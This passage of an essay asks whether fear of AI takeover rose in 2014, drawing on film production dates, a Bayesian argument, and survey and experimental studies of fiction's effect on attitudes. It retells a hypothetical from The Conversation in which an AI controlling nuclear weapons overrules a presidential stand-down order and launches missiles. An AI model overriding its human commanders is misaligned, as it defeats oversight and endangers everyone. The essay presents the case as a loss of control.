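| *Terminator Genisys* | April 2014 | July 2015 |

None of these stories began as a response to the warnings. All five crews had started work before Hawking's article appeared on 1 May 2014, though the *Terminator Genisys* crew started less than two weeks before it. Marvel announced the title *Age of Ultron* in July 2013, a year before Bostrom's book came out. The television drama *Humans*, which prompted Sample's article in *The Guardian*, was a remake of a Swedish series first broadcast in 2012.

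Late in the process, film-makers can still reshoot a scene, add a line of dialogue or emphasise a topical theme in the trailer. The warnings could therefore have affected details and publicity, but they could not have caused the cluster of releases in 2014 and 2015.

The same delay applies to the increase Noessel found from 2011. Studios must have chosen many of those films in 2009 or 2010, around when *The New York Times* began printing more about AI. Both increases could have had a common cause, such as the arrival of smartphones and voice assistants, but Stat Significant's explanation about spectacle would account for the films on its own.

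The five films in the table were released 12 to 18 months after filming began. If writing the script and raising the money took at least another year, a film inspired by the events of 2014 could hardly have reached cinemas before the second half of 2016. Short stories need no crew or studio, so magazines could have published stories inspired by those events much sooner, but none of the available lists covers enough magazines to show whether they did.

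So if studios had tried to profit from a newly frightened audience, takeover plots should have become more common from about 2017. Peiro and colleagues' list has eleven films from 2017 to 2019. Only *Terminator: Dark Fate*, the sixth film in a series that began in 1984, clearly has a takeover plot, and *Alien: Covenant* is a doubtful second. Eleven films are too few to rule out a modest rise, and television may have responded even if cinema did not. But Stat Significant, which covered far more films and continued into the 2020s, also found no lasting change in the proportion of villains.

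Release dates can be just as misleading for more recent films. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which Tom Cruise fights a rogue AI called the Entity, opened in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared. But the crew had started filming it in 2020.

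## What a long record of fiction can and cannot show

Many people who say that fear of AI is old point out that the takeover plot is old, but don't count films or stories. Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026), a South African column, argues that AI "isn't conceptually novel" and has therefore long been a subject for writers and film-makers. That is true, but it doesn't show that fear stayed level in 2014.

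### The same stories under either view

Suppose takeover fear either rose sharply between 2014 and 2016 or stayed at its baseline. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds of a rise:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if fear rose ÷ chance of the evidence if fear stayed level)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. *R.U.R.*, *Colossus* and *The Terminator* came out decades before 2014, so they would exist whatever happened to public fear that year. The table compares them with a survey result that nobody has. Its percentages are invented, and it assumes the reader starts with even odds.

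| Evidence | Chance if fear rose | Chance if fear stayed level | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a rise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of stories about machine revolt | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| A repeated question showing ten points more worry in 2015 than in 2013 | 60% | 5% | 12 | 12 to 1 |

The old stories don't change the odds, and another thousand wouldn't either, because each story has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it is equally likely under either hypothesis.

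A fear's familiarity could push the ratio either way. It may leave the fear little room to grow, which would push the ratio below 1, or make the fear easier to revive, which would push it above 1. Fear of AI did have room to grow in 2015, when fewer than half of Americans polled by Monmouth said they worried about AI threatening human existence.

The stories are, however, strong evidence that people had imagined a machine takeover before 2014. The 1920 play *R.U.R.*, for example, depicts robots overthrowing humans.

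### What a constant can explain

Something that was there all along can't explain why a change came when it did, even if the change depended on it. If people knew the story of the rebellious machine equally well in 2004 and 2014, the story doesn't explain why Hawking and Musk found such a large audience in 2014.

Fiction may be why the alarm took the form it did, with talk of demons and pictures of the Terminator. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. The students easily imagined bad futures, often taking them straight from films. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly vague, or amounted to robots doing the housework.

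Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, and one said that *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it. But most thought that films exaggerated, and placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. These students had learned to picture disaster from fiction but had not come to expect it. The group was small, and its members were young, educated and from non-technical subjects, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

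The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. They could still watch the old films, but AI had changed.

Fiction about robots has also changed over time. *The Artificial Alien* (Klass, 1983) found that the earliest robots in literature were flesh and blood and might be hostile in several ways, and that attitudes to robots changed considerably as writers made them mechanical. A critic could therefore stop arguing from the age of the fiction and try to match changes in fiction with changes in fear, but that would work only if fiction measures fear.

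### Whether fiction measures fear

People buy stories because they enjoy them, and the sales of detective novels don't show that readers expect to be murdered. Beth Singler, a researcher who has made a documentary about robots and pain, said in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that "dystopia can be fun." Films also need a conflict, as several of the Budapest students pointed out, and an obedient robot gives a scriptwriter little to work with.

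Fiction can also change because writers get bored with a plot. In 1964 Asimov complained that the pulp magazines had printed only one plot, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator", and presented himself as the man who had challenged it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Frankenstein Monster* calls this a little disingenuous, because Eando Binder and others had published stories about likeable robots before him. A fall in the number of murderous robots around 1940 could mean that writers wanted a new plot, even if readers were as nervous as ever.

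The number of robot stories is an unreliable measure of fear. The science-fiction publisher Baen describes robot stories as going "in and out of style", with a heyday probably from the 1940s to the early 1960s. Their number would suggest that the 1950s were a frightened decade, as Sherman supposed, but the best-known robots of those years were Asimov's, which were mostly servants and friends. When Ascher surveyed computer stories at the end of the period, she quoted a critic who found "here and there even a complacency" about keeping machines under physical control.

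Ascher thought the most widely read story in her survey was probably one from *The Saturday Evening Post*. In it, a woman tries to return $86.16 that the tax authorities refunded by mistake, and finally discovers that the boss is a computer. A machine is in charge, but the joke is about bureaucracy, and the story is closer to the complaint about people becoming numbers than to a fear of extinction.

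### Why the plot keeps coming back

Asimov introduced the term "Frankenstein complex" in his March 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". One character admits that the complex has "a certain justification" (quoted in Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex*) and says this is why robots have the First Law, against harming people. Asimov himself was less sympathetic and called it an "unreasoning human fear of robots". According to Aberystwyth University, he thought the story of Frankenstein was so influential partly because it expressed a deep fear of dangerous knowledge. He replied that people put safeguards into everything they make, such as hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, and that robots would have the Laws.

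Fear of forbidden knowledge is a poor explanation for *Frankenstein*. Mary Shelley's creature starts out gentle and turns violent after its maker abandons it, so the novel is at least as much about neglect. If the fear of knowledge is as old as the story of Adam and Eve, it can explain why writers in every period return to the plot, but not why alarm rose in one particular year.

Asimov also suggested why the fear might change over time. In a 1981 passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, he wrote that as human control decreases, the machine "becomes frightening in exact proportion". On this account, fear should grow when machines start doing things that their makers can't predict or stop. A surge in 2014 would then make sense as a response to progress in AI, with people describing their fear in words they already had from fiction.

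*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) offers a more systematic explanation, based on a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works. It identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, people want AI to give them power over others, and fear that it will turn on them. Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on who keeps control. On this view, the revolt plot recurs because a machine strong enough to defeat our enemies could also defeat us.

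In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 British adults to rate a statement of each hope and fear from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

| Hope | Excited | Concerned | Matching fear | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living forever | 25% | 21% | Becoming more machine than human | 8% | 38% |
| An easier life | 29% | 13% | Machines replacing people | 8% | 51% |
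| A perfect friend | 11% | 30% | Preferring AI to people | 8% | 51% |
| Smarter weapons | 17% | 34% | Computers becoming more powerful than us | 7% | 45% |

Two of the four hopes, the perfect friend and the smarter weapons, worried more people than they excited. That fits the idea that people see the danger in these hopes, though someone can dislike smarter weapons without expecting them to turn against their users. The statement in the bottom right of the table is milder than the uprising it was meant to represent, because a powerful computer might still obey.

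If hopes and fears about AI come in pairs, both should rise when AI looks promising. Fast and Horvitz found something like this in *The New York Times*, where optimistic and pessimistic articles about AI both became more common after 2009. The pairing is therefore compatible with a surge in fear, as is Asimov's second explanation.

### Whether fiction makes people afraid

Many more films about AI came out in the 2010s than in earlier decades. If such films frighten people, they could have increased worry about AI even without Hawking's warnings.

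In 2017 Liang and Lee published an analysis of Chapman University's 2015 survey of American fears. They averaged the answers to four questions on how much people feared robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. About 26% of the 1,489 people who answered were afraid or very afraid. Those who watched more science fiction were more fearful, but the correlation was only 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, someone who watches more than average has roughly a 52% chance of being more fearful than average, instead of 50%.

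Fear of loneliness (0.25) and fear of unemployment (0.23) predicted fear of robots much better than viewing did, which suggests that some people are more anxious in general. The question about viewing also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies. A single survey can't show whether the fear or the viewing came first, since nervous people may be drawn to frightening films.

Experiments can separate cause from correlation because researchers decide at random who sees what. In a 2018 experiment they described for Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample, chosen at random, answered the questions about films first, so that they would have fictional robots in mind. This made no significant difference to overall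 opposition to the weapons. Calling them "killer robots" made no significant difference either. That result agreed with an earlier survey, from which Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if they had answered the film questions first. The first result is only a correlation, because people chose how much science fiction to watch. The second is better evidence of an effect because the question order was random, but it appeared only among the keenest fans, and neither result measures fear of an AI takeover.

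Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closer to testing the warnings of 2014. In March 2020 they showed 1,936 Americans a definition of AI. They also randomly assigned people to read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both messages, or neither. The second message is almost what Hawking told the BBC. Some people also saw pictures of virtual assistants, of friendly robots, or of Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron.

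On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, the average was 2.41 after the warning, 2.50 after no message and 2.59 after the promise. Only the gap between the warning and the promise was larger than chance would usually produce. The frightening pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw those pictures with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the promise beside pictures of Alexa and Siri. Reading one sentence once is limited exposure, and the warning was attributed to an unnamed "some" rather than to a famous physicist. Still, if Hawking's words had been frightening in themselves, they should have lowered support more.

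Six months later the team questioned 1,205 of the same people again. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) examined whether science-fiction viewers had changed their minds more than others. After allowing for age, politics and other differences, people who watched science fiction nearly every day had become about 0.06 points more favourable to AI than people who rarely did, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 points less favourable to 0.24 points more. Surveying the same people twice rules out some, but not all, of the explanations that a single survey leaves open.

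Brewer and colleagues also asked what first came to mind when people thought of AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction and 13% mentioned a danger, but only 56 people, or 3%, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Heavy viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to mention a danger, but people who followed technology news were. In the British survey, only 14 of the 622 people who described AI in their own words referred to fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

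Some studies link science fiction to more favourable attitudes. Appel and co-authors showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. The robot film gave viewers a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, which was linked to a more receptive attitude towards them, though a film about a murderous robot might have had a different effect. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,035 Americans in which science-fiction viewers were more supportive of AI-generated art and also more likely to believe that image generators would take jobs.

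These studies compare keen viewers with occasional ones, so they can't measure an effect that everybody shares. The student who had never seen *The Terminator* would count as unexposed in any of them, even though he knew the plot. Such stories may have made whole populations more nervous about machines. But an influence that nearly everyone has felt since the 1980s is another constant, so it can't explain a rise in 2014.

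### From an old fear to an unfounded one

Some critics go further and treat the age of the fear as a reason to think it mistaken. Bostrom has imagined a machine that uses up the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* dismisses this as "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice, a poem from 1797". Wiener, Dietterich and Horvitz used the same fable to warn about machines that follow instructions too literally. An old fear can be well founded, as the fear of plague was, so the poem's age has no bearing on whether computers behave this way.

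A better argument starts from the causes of the fear. If Asimov was right that the fear is unreasoning, people would be afraid of robots whether or not robots were dangerous. The fear, like the old stories, would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would be evidence of neither danger nor safety. Wiener's example of the bottle factory doesn't depend on anybody being afraid, so showing that the fear is unreasoning would not weaken his argument.

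Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real problems because they sound like film plots. A few of their students had become more positive about AI in reaction to films they found too gloomy.

An article in The Conversation from late 2016 shows how this can happen. Its author suspected that science fiction and industry hype had overcome people's judgement, and argued that AI was more likely to fail through incompetence than malice. In the author's example, a computer controlling America's nuclear weapons mistakes an accident for an attack. The president orders it to stand down, but it interprets the tremor in his voice as a sign of coercion and launches the missiles. The author offered this as an alternative to machines turning on us, but a machine that overrules its commander and destroys humanity has escaped human control, whatever its motives.

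### From past false alarms to the present one

The title of Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* suggests a different argument, that the latest warning is probably wrong because the earlier ones were. This argument depends on past false alarms, and there are fewer of those than it seems. *R.U.R.* was a play, not a forecast. Turing allowed a thousand years and Wiener gave no date, so neither has been proved wrong yet. The newspapers that wrote of "the monster in control" in the 1940s are better candidates, as is Warwick, who told humans in 1997 that their time was up.

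Past false alarms are a reason to give a new warning less weight, but there is a limit to how far they should lower our estimate of the danger. Suppose that, before anyone gives a warning, there is a 10% chance that a new kind of machine is dangerous. If good judges warn about 90% of dangerous machines and only 10% of harmless ones, a warning from them raises that chance to 50%. If bad judges warn about 90% of both, their warning leaves it at 10%. A run of false alarms is a reason to think we are listening to bad judges, so it can bring the figure down from 50% to 10%. It can't bring it below 10% unless people are more likely to give warnings when machines are safe.

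Defenders of the later warnings reply that the earlier machines lacked the abilities people feared. ENIAC did arithmetic and could not have taken over the world, so the fact that it didn't is no evidence about whether much cleverer machines are dangerous.

Sceptics reply that people who raised earlier alarms also believed their machines had the necessary abilities or soon would. In November 1946, according to Oxford University Press, newspapers wrote that Turing expected questioning a machine to become no harder than questioning a person. It took more than 75 years for this to become true in everyday life. Those who gave warnings in 2014 were also judging what machines would soon be able to do, and could have been just as far off. The writer in The Conversation thought they were, because the program that had won at Go only refined techniques from the 1980s with more data and computing power.

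This answer is a good reason to distrust predicted dates. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a machine with such abilities would be hard to control. Wiener could make that claim without knowing when anyone would build one. The answer also becomes less convincing as machines gain those abilities, whether or not the techniques behind them are new. The Budapest students interviewed in 2021–22 often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. By 2024–25 that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already moving into artists' work.
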